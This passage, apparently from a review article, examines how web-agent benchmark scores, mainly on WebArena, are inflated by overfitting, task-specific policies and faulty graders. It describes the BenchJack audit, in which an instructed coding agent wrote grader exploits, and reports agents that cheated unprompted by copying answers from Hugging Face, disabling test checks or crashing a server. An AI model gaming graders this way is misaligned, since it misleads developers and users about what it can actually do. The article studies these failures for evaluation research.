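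Repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring prompt inflates scores even if no prompt uses a shortcut. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 60% and are each tested on 165 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 3.8 points, and if the scores are independent, the best of them will average about 67%. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the same danger in machine learning competitions, where participants who keep resubmitting to a leaderboard may overfit to the data behind it.

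*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve other agents' harnesses, guards against this by withholding the test tasks until the search is over. A prompt that won by luck will usually score lower on those tasks. The click-first prompt will score lower only if the right product is listed first less often on the test pages.

Selecting by score also finds real improvements. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, the original harness answered questions by searching twice, but its second search only restated the question. It never found the article on a film producer in 128 attempts. The tuned harness used its second search to look up the name found by the first, and it found the article in 125 of 128 attempts. The same change should help with many other questions.

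The tuned harness raised the success rate by 25 points on a set of legal cases used in the tuning, but it produced only small gains on two of the three datasets not used in the tuning. When each task allowed 64 attempts and counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the tuned harness did worse than the original on all three of those datasets.

A developer can also skip the search and write the shortcut by hand. Kapoor and colleagues consider this more serious than test questions appearing in a model's training data, because the developer can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent, even unintentionally. Their example is STeP, a WebArena agent with hand-written policies for known tasks.

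### Memorised action sequences

In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result, so the agent can store a list of clicks that worked once and repeat it after every reset without looking at the page. This shortcut is cruder than strategy A in the toy shop, which at least depends on a search result being there to click.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with Atari games, which start in the same state and respond identically to identical actions. An algorithm called the Brute records the action sequences it has tried and their scores. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one, and never needs to interpret the screen image.

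The researchers then introduced "sticky actions". At every step there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen:

| Average score | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
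| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored far above DQN in the deterministic test, but DQN scored higher once a modest disturbance was added. Methods like the Brute still do well when only the starting state is random, because everything after the start remains deterministic.

The determinism that makes web benchmarks reproducible also lets an agent complete a task by replaying a stored list of clicks. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), for instance, fixes the starting data for all of its 1,800 tasks on 10 websites.

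*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that current benchmarks are not deterministic and calls WebArena and several others "partially stochastic". Leftover data and posting limits do disturb WebArena, but these are unintended side effects of running it, and most click sequences may still work. Real sites vary much more because of A/B tests (which show different visitors different versions of a page), personalisation, rate limits and defences against bots. The paper argues that rebuilding websites for agents is more practical than making agents handle this variation. Replaying stored actions would be a sensible method on sites rebuilt that way.

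Some agents already plan whole sequences of actions in advance. *ActionEngine* (2026) explores a site beforehand, maps its pages and buttons, and then writes one complete program for each task. It completed 91.2% of 655 WebArena tasks. The map describes how the site works rather than the answers to particular tasks, so it should help with new tasks on the same site. The agent still needs to fall back on looking at the page when the interface has changed. Cruder recordings, such as stored screen coordinates, have no such fallback. According to *EchoPath* (2026), stored coordinates fail when a window moves, the resolution changes or an update alters the layout.

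Agents can copy earlier attempts much more when the environment is fixed. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gives robot-arm agents a memory of earlier attempts and measures how often they move an arm to within 1 cm of a stored position. In successful attempts at tasks with only one layout, the median share of such moves was 76%, compared with 3% for agents without the memory. On unseen layouts, the median for agents with the memory was 11%. These agents could evidently succeed without copying positions, since 215 of the successful attempts were on unseen layouts, but a test on one layout would not have shown whether they could.

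### When a reward is hackable

The grader in the toy shop is always right. Real graders make mistakes, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for when an imperfect reward leaves room for reward hacking. Write J_true(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J_proxy(π) for its average reward from the grader. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

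J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

In other words, a change of policy can improve the grade while making the work worse.

WebArena's forum task, whose grader checks for the words "a car in NYC", meets this condition. Suppose one policy always posts just those four words, which earns 1 from the grader and a true reward of 0. Another policy always asks the full question but writes "New York City" instead of "NYC" in 30% of its posts, so it averages 0.7 from the grader and has a true reward of 1. Tuning that moves the agent from the second policy to the first raises its grader score but lowers its true reward from 1 to 0.

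In simple cases, a grader can be safe without checking everything. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot never acts at random, a reward for cleaning just the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more.

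Even this safety is lost when the robot can act randomly. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the first robot higher while the true reward ranks the second higher. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, once the set of policies includes every random mixture of actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

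Language models normally choose their actions with some randomness, so nearly every web grader is hackable in this sense, and the definition does little to distinguish good graders from bad ones. It requires only that a bad policy exists, which training may never find. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a less strict definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the agent before tuning, the proxy is hackable only if maximising it through tuning would leave the agent worse than it was, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

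Neither definition covers the toy shop, because the grader's reward and the true reward are identical on every training page. No policy can raise one while lowering the other on those pages, and the damage appears only when the pages change.

### The CoinRun experiments

Much of the evidence that agents overfit to fixed environments comes from video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on anything from 100 levels to an unlimited supply and test them on levels they had never played. All the agents had the same amount of training.

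| Training levels | Small network: training / test success (%) | Larger network: training / test success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

Choosing among the small networks by training score would select the one trained on 100 levels, which did worst on new levels. The number of levels an agent needs depends on the network and the game. In a maze game, the larger type of network with added memory still scored 99.2% on its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5% on new ones. These results don't show how many websites a web agent needs, because the networks started with no knowledge of the games, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about online shops before tuning.

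The toy shop suggests one reason why more levels help. Suppose the right product is first on 80% of all pages in the shop, so that reading is the better strategy overall. In a random sample of 20 pages, there is a 7% chance that it is first on 19 or 20 of them, which would make clicking the first result look better. In a sample of 200 pages, the chance that it is first on more than 90% of them is below one in a thousand. A larger sample therefore removes shortcuts that exist by accident, but not one that holds on every page.

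CoinRun contained a shortcut of that kind, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. It had apparently learned to move right, not to reach the coin or the wall.

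A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how a success rate can hide a shortcut. Its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a program that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, just by bumping into it.

This result also changes how we should interpret the table above, because the coin was on the right in Cobbe and colleagues' test levels too. An agent could therefore score 98% on unseen levels without learning to look for coins. The levels differed in how their obstacles were arranged, so the test measured how well agents handled new arrangements.

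### What variation removes

A small amount of the right variation can discourage a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

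The 2% result is surprising because running right loses so little reward, only about 0.9 percentage points on average if it still catches about 55% of the randomly placed coins. But for training to favour the alternative, the shortcut only has to become worse than it, and looking for the coin probably takes a competent player very little extra effort.

In the toy shop, moving the right product off the top of 6% of the pages where it was first lowers q from 0.95 to 0.893, which is just enough for training to favour reading. Moving it on half of those pages lowers q to 0.475, and training then favours reading about 60 times as strongly.

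Small variations in the training environment don't always prevent shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with it placed randomly in a region around that corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

Varying one feature of an environment does not remove shortcuts based on other features. If every correct product in the toy shop has a "bestseller" badge, the agent can learn to click the badge even if a developer shuffles the results on every page. CoinRun's levels varied in their obstacles, height and length, but none of that variation discouraged running right. Training a web agent on several versions of a site should make it less dependent on one layout, but a four-word forum post will pass WebArena's grader in any layout unless developers change the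 grader.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will use. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with rewards for reaching a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, so the reward alone could not explain the preference.

Like training data, a held-out set exposes only the shortcuts that fail on it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out set should differ from its training set. An agent that books flights on one site needs testing on changed versions of that site, and an agent for the whole web needs testing on new kinds of tasks. They reviewed 17 agent benchmarks and judged that eight were meant to cover any task in a broad domain such as web browsing.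 Only one of the eight held out whole tasks or had announced plans to do so.

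## The STeP agent: policies written for known tasks

STeP, built mainly at ASAPP Research, was the top agent on the WebArena leaderboard in mid-2024. It completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the 14.41% that Zhou and colleagues reported for their best agent. Its developers achieved this by writing instructions for the kinds of task in the benchmark.

### How STeP works

In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) address a problem with long prompts. An agent that has to post on a forum, look up orders and search a map needs instructions for all three, but a model given all of them at once attends less to the ones it needs. They therefore wrote 14 short prompts for WebArena, each for one kind of job, such as finding a customer or listing products. They call each prompt a policy because it determines how the agent acts while that prompt is in use.

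The software keeps the active policies in a stack, and only the top one controls the browser. At each step, that policy does one of three things:

- It acts on the page, for example by clicking a link.
- It calls another policy, which goes on top of the stack with an empty history.
- It finishes, leaves the stack and hands its result to the policy below.

To post a question about Pittsburgh, for instance, the base policy calls `find_subreddit`, which opens the list of forums, picks the right one and returns control. The base policy then fills in the post.

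The developers count at least 50 of WebArena's 170 task types as covered by the 14 policies. STeP's success rate on the forum was 59%, compared with 11% for an earlier GPT-4 agent, but in the shop's administration panel it was only 24%, compared with 10%. Part of the gain came from the written guidance and part from dividing that guidance into separate policies. The earlier agent scored 15% overall, a single prompt with up to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of the guidance scored 23%, and the separate policies scored 33%. The split between these two effects is only approximate, because the length limit may have kept some of the guidance out of the single prompt.

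STeP's reported score is also slightly uncertain. The project page of Sodhi and colleagues gives 35.8%, but the current version of their paper gives 33.5% on 804 tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that the developers had dropped eight tasks for unclear reasons, which could have raised the score by less than half a point. They also found failed tasks listed as successes in the developers' logs. However, the forum's posting limit may have lowered the score by interfering with 30 of the 129 forum tasks.

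### Rules that fit one site

Some forum tasks require the agent to open a user's profile, which a person would do by clicking the user's name next to a post. STeP's `find_user` policy has the model add `/user/` and the name to the forum's address, so AdamCannon's profile opens in one step at `/user/AdamCannon`. This works in WebArena because every reset restores the same software with the same address scheme. If the forum's owners moved profiles to `/members/`, the old address would lead to an error page, but clicking the name would still open the profile.

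Other policies contain similar knowledge. The agent sorts products by adding a code to the shop's URL, and it must never type "CMU" into the map search, which doesn't recognize the abbreviation. The policy for questions about orders says that the agent can't change an order's delivery address and should answer "N/A" if asked to, the response WebArena expects for impossible tasks. In a shop that allows such changes, the agent would wrongly refuse the request.

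Kapoor and colleagues warn that small risks compound when a task needs many policy calls. If each call works with probability p, independently of the others, all n calls work with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98 and n = 30,

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

So if one call in fifty fails, nearly half of such tasks fail. Completing 90% of them would require each call to work about 99.65% of the time.

Thirty calls would be a lot for STeP, which took ten actions per WebArena task on average. With three calls, the chance of success is 94%. Failures caused by site changes are also correlated across calls. Once a site moves its profiles, `find_user` fails every time until somebody rewrites it, while tasks that need no profile are unaffected. If each of the 14 policies had an independent 2% chance of being out of date, a task that used all of them would have a 75% chance of every policy working, however often it called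 each one.

STeP may also recover from a wrong address, because its policies are instructions to a language model, which receives the error page and can try another route. Building addresses can be safer than clicking through pages. In *ColorBrowserAgent*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a web agent in a commercial travel planner that builds addresses where it can, because they consider clicking more fragile.

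### Why the score can mislead a buyer

Kapoor and colleagues criticize WebArena more than STeP. A company choosing an agent wants to know how well it will do on the company's own tasks. Agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, so a developer can read them all and write guidance for the common types. Since WebArena has no held-out tasks, the company can't tell from the leaderboard whether that guidance would help with other tasks.

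Kapoor and colleagues apply their rule, that held-out sets should differ more for more general agents, at four levels of generality. They also count how many of the 17 benchmarks in their review comply:

| Level of generality | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One unchanging kind of task, such as US school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
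| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that changes its layout | Examples unlike those used for tuning | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks comply, even though Kapoor and colleagues also accepted a stated intention to create a suitable held-out set. The count involves judgement, because many benchmark makers don't say how general they want agents to be. MINT and τ-bench fail even though their makers had announced new tasks, because they hadn't promised to hold those tasks out. WebShop passes, and its makers also tested their shopping agent on real sites such as Amazon.

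WebArena lacks the tests it would need as either a task-specific or a domain-general benchmark. The first would require changed versions of its sites. The second, which is how Kapoor and colleagues classify WebArena, would require unfamiliar tasks, such as booking a train, and unfamiliar websites. They predict that STeP would score drastically lower on unfamiliar sites because none of its policies would apply. They hold benchmark makers responsible for preventing such shortcuts, since designing a test without them is easier than inspecting every agent.

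Later results on WebChoreArena, which sets new, harder tasks on WebArena's own sites, partly bear on the prediction. Wang and colleagues list STeP at 3.1% and a plain agent from the BrowserGym toolkit at 21.2%. Both agents faced the same tasks, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap. STeP's policies, which the plain agent lacks, may have hindered it.

However, the comparison is fair only if both agents used the same model. Wang and colleagues took the scores from another paper and say that they all come from GPT-5. But STeP's score is the only one on their list below 20%, and its developers originally ran it on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model. If the 3.1% also came from an older model, we can learn little about STeP's policies from the comparison.

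### An agent that serves only one site

Kapoor and colleagues grant that STeP's developers, unlike WebArena's, wanted to combine policies for tasks known in advance, and that the design makes sense for that aim. Sodhi and colleagues themselves list the manual work as a limitation, because somebody has to identify the common subtasks and write the prompts for each new domain.

The STeP paper's airline experiment shows where writing policies for known tasks could be useful, since an airline whose staff do the same few jobs all day doesn't need an agent that can also post on a forum. The paper introduces a simulated customer-service system with five tasks, including cancelling a booking and changing a passenger's details. STeP completed 86% of the attempts, compared with 48% for a single prompt that also contained examples.

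The design can also work on other sites when its prompts are general enough. Sodhi and colleagues ran a small test of flight searches on three live airline sites, with ten runs on each, and gave STeP examples only from JetBlue's site. They report that STeP also worked on the American and United sites, while the single prompt did not.

It is fine for an agent that will only be used on one site to know that site well. It can still overfit in ways that matter to its users, because they will bring new tasks and the site will change. The held-out set should therefore contain new tasks on the same site and tasks on later versions of it, but it doesn't need to include other sites.

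Wang and colleagues ran the test with new tasks. People watched their agent fail on WebArena's sites and wrote 52 short tips in less than one person-day of work. The tips describe how a site works and leave out the steps for particular tasks. The team then froze the tips and tried the agent on WebChoreArena with and without them:

| Success on WebChoreArena (%) | Without tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
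| Shop | 38.5 | 43.6 |
| Forum | 27.5 | 44.0 |
| Administration panel | 52.2 | 58.7 |
| GitLab | 33.9 | 53.5 |
| Overall | 34.4 | 47.4 |

If the overall rates cover the benchmark's 532 simulated tasks, the 13-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On a 165-task subset of WebArena, removing the component that supplies the tips lowered the score from 72.6% to 65.4%. The tips helped at least as much on new tasks as on WebArena's own, which is strong evidence that they are not overfitted to those tasks. They could still be overfitted to one version of the sites, because WebChoreArena uses the same copies as WebArena.

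Results from the travel planner are also encouraging. Wang and colleagues report over 95% task success in areas where the agent had accumulated tips, one of the few published success rates from commercial use. But that rate covers only selected kinds of request, and the live comparison was with a search-engine system, so it doesn't show how the same agent would have done without the tips.

### The best WebArena scores in 2026

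Steel.dev now lists five systems above 65%, led by WebTactix. IBM's CUGA, which led in early 2025, is seventh.

| System | Score (%) | Reported | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTactix | 74.3 | February 2026 | Tree search with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| OpAgent | 71.6 | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, plus a specially trained model that locates items on the page |
| ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2 | December 2025 | GPT-5 with 52 site tips |
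| Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0 | October 2025 | A coding agent with a service for finding items in screenshots |
| DeepSky Agent | 66.9 | September 2025 | Undisclosed |
| CUGA | 61.7 | February 2025 | An agent refined through repeated evaluation |

The WebTactix score leaves out 13 tasks. WebTactix's 594 successes are 73.2% of all 812 tasks, still below the human rate of 78.24%. Each score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

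At least one of these systems, ColorBrowserAgent, uses site-specific guidance. If its developers drew that guidance from failures on the 812 test tasks, its WebArena score partly measures performance on tasks it was tuned for, and its 47.4% on WebChoreArena better indicates how it handles new tasks. The same doubt applies to CUGA. *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) attributes CUGA's gains partly to repeated rounds of evaluation, analysis and refinement. Any such tuning on the test tasks would have favoured changes that suit those tasks. WebTactix relies on a general search method, but its developers may still have adjusted the prompts to the benchmark.

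*ActionEngine* maps a site before working on it. Before the test, it carries out one generated task for every WebArena template and corrects any errors this reveals in its map. It doesn't see the test tasks or the names and dates in them, which protects against memorised answers. But because the agent has practised every template, the test doesn't measure how well it handles new types of task.

High scores don't require this much site knowledge. Yang and colleagues compared AgentOccam with seven earlier agents and marked only STeP as using task-specific strategies. AgentOccam used generic rules and still beat the previous best agent by 9.8 points. But its developers also designed with WebArena in mind, adding a command that returns the agent to the benchmark's home page, which links to all the sites.

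*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, attributes the rise in WebArena scores from about 14% to 61.7% to designs with separate parts for planning, acting and memory, which several teams adopted independently. It argues that the rise is therefore unlikely to be the result of a single entrant gaming the benchmark. The agreement between teams is good evidence that the designs help, but the teams may still have overfitted, because they could all tune on the same public tasks.

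A new benchmark avoids some of this problem because developers have had little time to tune for it. On *WebArena-Pro*, two general coding agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, share the best score of 62.3%. WebArena-Pro's sites and tasks differ from WebArena's, so the 12-point gap between that score and WebTactix's doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

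## WebArena's graders: passing tasks that were not done

All the WebArena scores above depend on a grader that can pass tasks the agent never did. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind ColorBrowserAgent, measured how far an agent could exploit such graders. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark's software and write an exploit, a program that earns the highest possible score without doing the work. They audited ten agent benchmarks, and the exploits passed nearly every task on nine of them, including all 812 on WebArena.

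### How the audit worked

BenchJack first identifies which programs do the grading, where the reference answers are, and which of the grader's inputs the agent can influence. It then checks the code against eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues drew from past incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official test program, and revises it to pass more tasks. The rules allowed only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. The audit recorded 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks.

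WebArena had two main design flaws. An agent could reach the reference answers through its browser and copy one instead of finding it in the shop or the forum. The text matching was also so loose that an answer could pass by happening to contain the right number or a "yes". Both flaws could help a weak model as much as a strong one.

The figure of 812 probably overstates what a browser agent could do alone. For 335 tasks, or 41%, the grader checks only the text of the answer, so a copied reference answer would pass. For tasks where the grader inspects a page afterwards, the exploit used a stand-in website that displayed whatever the grader checked for. The program acting as the agent also answered the calls to the model judge. A real agent controls neither the website nor the judge. If it knew the grader's conditions, it could still make the smallest change that meets them, like the four-word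 forum post, but it would have to make that change on the actual site.

Wang and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but by the definitions used so far, an agent that copies correct answers is overfitting, like one that uses a lookup table. Wrongly passing an answer, such as the four-word post, adds to the first of the three terms, grading error, while a copied correct answer adds to the second, because the agent has nothing to copy when it gets new tasks on the same sites.

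### The repair loop

A second coding agent then repaired each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked the repaired version. In WebArena, the repairs moved the reference answers out of the browser's reach, limited answer length and marked off the agent's text from the model judge's instructions. The original exploit stopped working, but BenchJack found a new one that passed 52 of the 812 tasks, all through the remaining loose text matching.

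| Benchmark | What agents do | First exploit (% of tasks passed) | New exploit after one round of repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use websites | 100 | 6 |
| OSWorld | Use a desktop computer | 100 | 8 |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 33 | 15 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix software | 100 | 23 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software | 100 | 80 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a command line | 100 | 95 |

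According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether repairs to a grader keep working is whether the agent can alter what the grader reads. A Terminal-Bench agent has full control of the container (an isolated software environment) in which the tests later run, so it can replace the software that reports the results, and no patch to the grading code can prevent this. A WebArena agent normally controls only a browser, and the grader runs outside that browser.

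Wang and colleagues repeatedly attacked and repaired the first four benchmarks in the table. The hackable share, the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by an exploit, fell to zero for WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds.

A hackable share of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but some may remain. Claude Code powered both the attacker and the repairer, so they may miss the same flaws, and a different model or a patient person might find more. The hackable share also doesn't show whether the repaired grader still accepts correct work, since a grader that rejected every attempt would also score zero. For instance, the limit on answer length might fail an agent that correctly lists a very large number of products.

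### What agents do without being asked to cheat

BenchJack's developers instructed it to look for exploits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown models using these exploits in normal tests, and that some might be hard for a model to construct. A benchmark can therefore be fully hackable even if none of its published scores were inflated by cheating. Measuring any inflation requires reading the logs of ordinary runs.

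Princeton's HAL team, whose Online-Mind2Web results were discussed earlier, did this for other benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. They found that many agents, without being asked to, looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and took the answer instead of doing the task.

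The study did not include WebArena, though one of its four benchmarks, AssistantBench, consists of web tasks. WebArena's agents work mostly on local sites, so they have less reason to search the wider internet. But an agent may be able to leave those sites if the testing machine is online, and Wang and colleagues include WebArena among the benchmarks whose answers an agent can access.

The logs also showed that test data had leaked into one harness for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The leak had nothing to do with the agents' choices. The HAL team discovered it only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

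Hamin and Edelman give actual rates. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, and in 2025 they searched its old evaluation logs for successes that came from cheating:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs, lower bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1 |
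| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2 |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended vulnerability | 4.8 |

These successes counted toward the benchmark success rate, so cheating accounted for at least 0.3 percentage points of the score on Cybench, about the same on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8 points on CVE-Bench. These amounts are small compared with the gaps of 20 or 30 points discussed earlier, but they can still distort comparisons because some models cheat more than others. NIST reports that three of the four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 and one from o3, both OpenAI models, and none from the other nine models tested.

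These rates are lower bounds because the search can miss cases. Several reviewer models read each log alongside the intended solution and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the agent had cheated. NIST counted only cases with an average rating of at least 5.

Other tests have found much more cheating. NIST describes an experiment by Scale AI, an evaluation company, in which blocking access to Hugging Face lowered models' performance by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic rewrote benchmark tasks so that no honest solution existed, and some leading models then cheated in most cases. Wang and colleagues say that a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from a project's history. How often an agent cheats seems to depend heavily on how easy the shortcut is to reach and how hard the task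 is to do honestly, as in the toy shop.

None of these rates comes from WebArena, and NIST's rates cover only coding and cybersecurity. Agents in those fields can run code, which NIST says opens many unintended routes to a solution. An agent that can only click and type has fewer routes, but newer web agents also write scripts. The rate for web agents could be lower or higher than NIST's, and finding out would require searching their logs.

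### Correct work that the grader rejects

WebArena's grader also fails tasks that were done, and for ordinary agents this error appears to be larger. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the verdicts of automatic graders with those of experts who reviewed recorded attempts by web agents. WebArena's rule-based grader gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 30.8%, while the experts gave it 55.1%.

Two measures separate a grader's errors. Precision is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the grader passed. If P is the precision and R the recall, then

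P × B = R × T1,

because both sides give the share of attempts that succeeded and also passed. So B = T1 × R/P. Across all the benchmarks in the study, the rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. R/P is then 0.67, so they reported about two thirds of the true success rate.

The grader's precision on WebArena was 79.0%. If that figure, which covers several agents, also holds for Claude, its 30.8% pass rate consists of about 24 points of real successes and 6 points of wrongful passes. The grader must then have missed about 31 points of real successes. The first term is about −24 points for this agent because the missed successes more than offset the wrongful passes. Tuning could multiply those wrongful passes, and the next section looks at what happens when grader errors become part of the reward.

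Model judges had lower precision than the rules, ranging from 52.5% to 69.8% across the benchmarks. Even for the best judge, about 30% of the attempts it passed were actually failures. The experts agreed on only 89.3% of verdicts, so some of these errors are cases on which reasonable people differ.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 80% of successful attempts and 15% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the judge passes 48 real successes and 6 failures in every 100 attempts, which is a precision of 89%. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the same judge passes 16 real successes and 12 failures, so its precision drops to 57%. This is one reason WebJudge's good agreement with people on Operator's attempts doesn't contradict the low figures in *AgentRewardBench*.

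The human review by Gan and colleagues found fewer wrongful failures on WebArena. They tested GPT-5.5 in four setups, with 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guides to the sites:

| Successes out of 165 tasks | Original grader | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guides | 49 | 58 |
| 15 actions, with guides | 49 | 61 |
| 25 actions, no guides | 43 | 57 |
| 25 actions, with guides | 51 | 63 |

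The review added between 5.5 and 8.5 points, compared with 24 for Claude. Gan and colleagues changed a failure to a success only if the agent had demonstrably met every requirement and they could trace the rejection to formatting, literal matching or another documented limit of the grader. The agents and harnesses also differed between the two studies, so the size of the grading error on WebArena remains unclear.

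Wrongful failures lowered some scores more than others, which changed the comparisons. With ten extra actions, the agent without guides had six fewer successes by the grader's count but only one fewer by the reviewers' count. With a limit of 15 actions, the guides appeared useless by the grader's count but added three successes in the review. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, but a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest would still have acted on them and seen no reason to keep the guides at 15 actions.

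The grader can also fail correct work for reasons other than formatting. Gan and colleagues found that it sometimes missed a successful change to a site, or failed an agent that reached a valid result but ended with the wrong kind of final action. Miyai and colleagues add that some WebArena instructions are so vague that a reasonable answer can fail.

Some developers have dealt with this by changing the grader. *Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's single model judgement, made grading stricter where a matching fragment of text had been enough, and made it more lenient about harmless differences in wording. It also corrected errors in the tasks, from typos to logical contradictions that had affected the results. These changes may all be improvements, but a score from a developer's private version of the grader is hard to compare with anyone else's.

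### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified*, which its makers presented at a workshop in December 2025, offers everyone similar repairs and leaves the sites as they were. Its documentation describes the main changes:

- The agent returns its answer in a fixed structure, stating what kind of task it did (retrieving information, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded and any data it found.
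- The grader converts dates, currencies and other common types of data to a standard form before comparing them. "Jan" and "January" therefore match, and the grader needs neither fragments of text nor a model judge.
- Specific codes such as "not found" or "permission denied" replace the catch-all "N/A" for impossible tasks.
- To see what the agent did on a site, the grader reads a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, so a change in page layout doesn't break the check.

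The documentation gives an example of a wrongful pass that the new grader prevents. An agent is supposed to report some data but only opens the page that contains it. The original grader passed the attempt because the agent had reached the page, but the new one fails it because the agent never reported the data.

The recordings also let testers grade old attempts again without running the websites. If someone finds another flaw in the grader, they can correct the scores of every agent whose recordings still exist.

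The fixed structure could cause new wrongful failures, since an agent that finds the right data but mislabels the task loses the point. The makers argue that modern models rarely have trouble producing valid structured answers, but a valid answer can still contain the wrong label. An agent tuned on this benchmark could also gain points by learning the labels, which wouldn't help users who only want the data.

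*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer wrongful failures, based on tests of one baseline agent. If this is a relative reduction, an agent with 30 wrongful failures per 100 attempts would still have about 27. The figure also doesn't show how far the success rate moved, because the stricter checks remove wrongful passes too. Measuring the net effect for leaderboard agents would require grading the same attempts by both methods. OpenAI's 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on the repaired edition therefore can't be ranked against the scores near 72% on the original.

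Even scores on the repaired edition don't always cover the same tasks. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents a tool that gives agents access to websites, reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. The repaired edition also has a "Hard" subset for cheaper testing, with 137 tasks in its paper and 258 in its current release, so a score on the subset means little without the version.

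### Normal maturation or security by design

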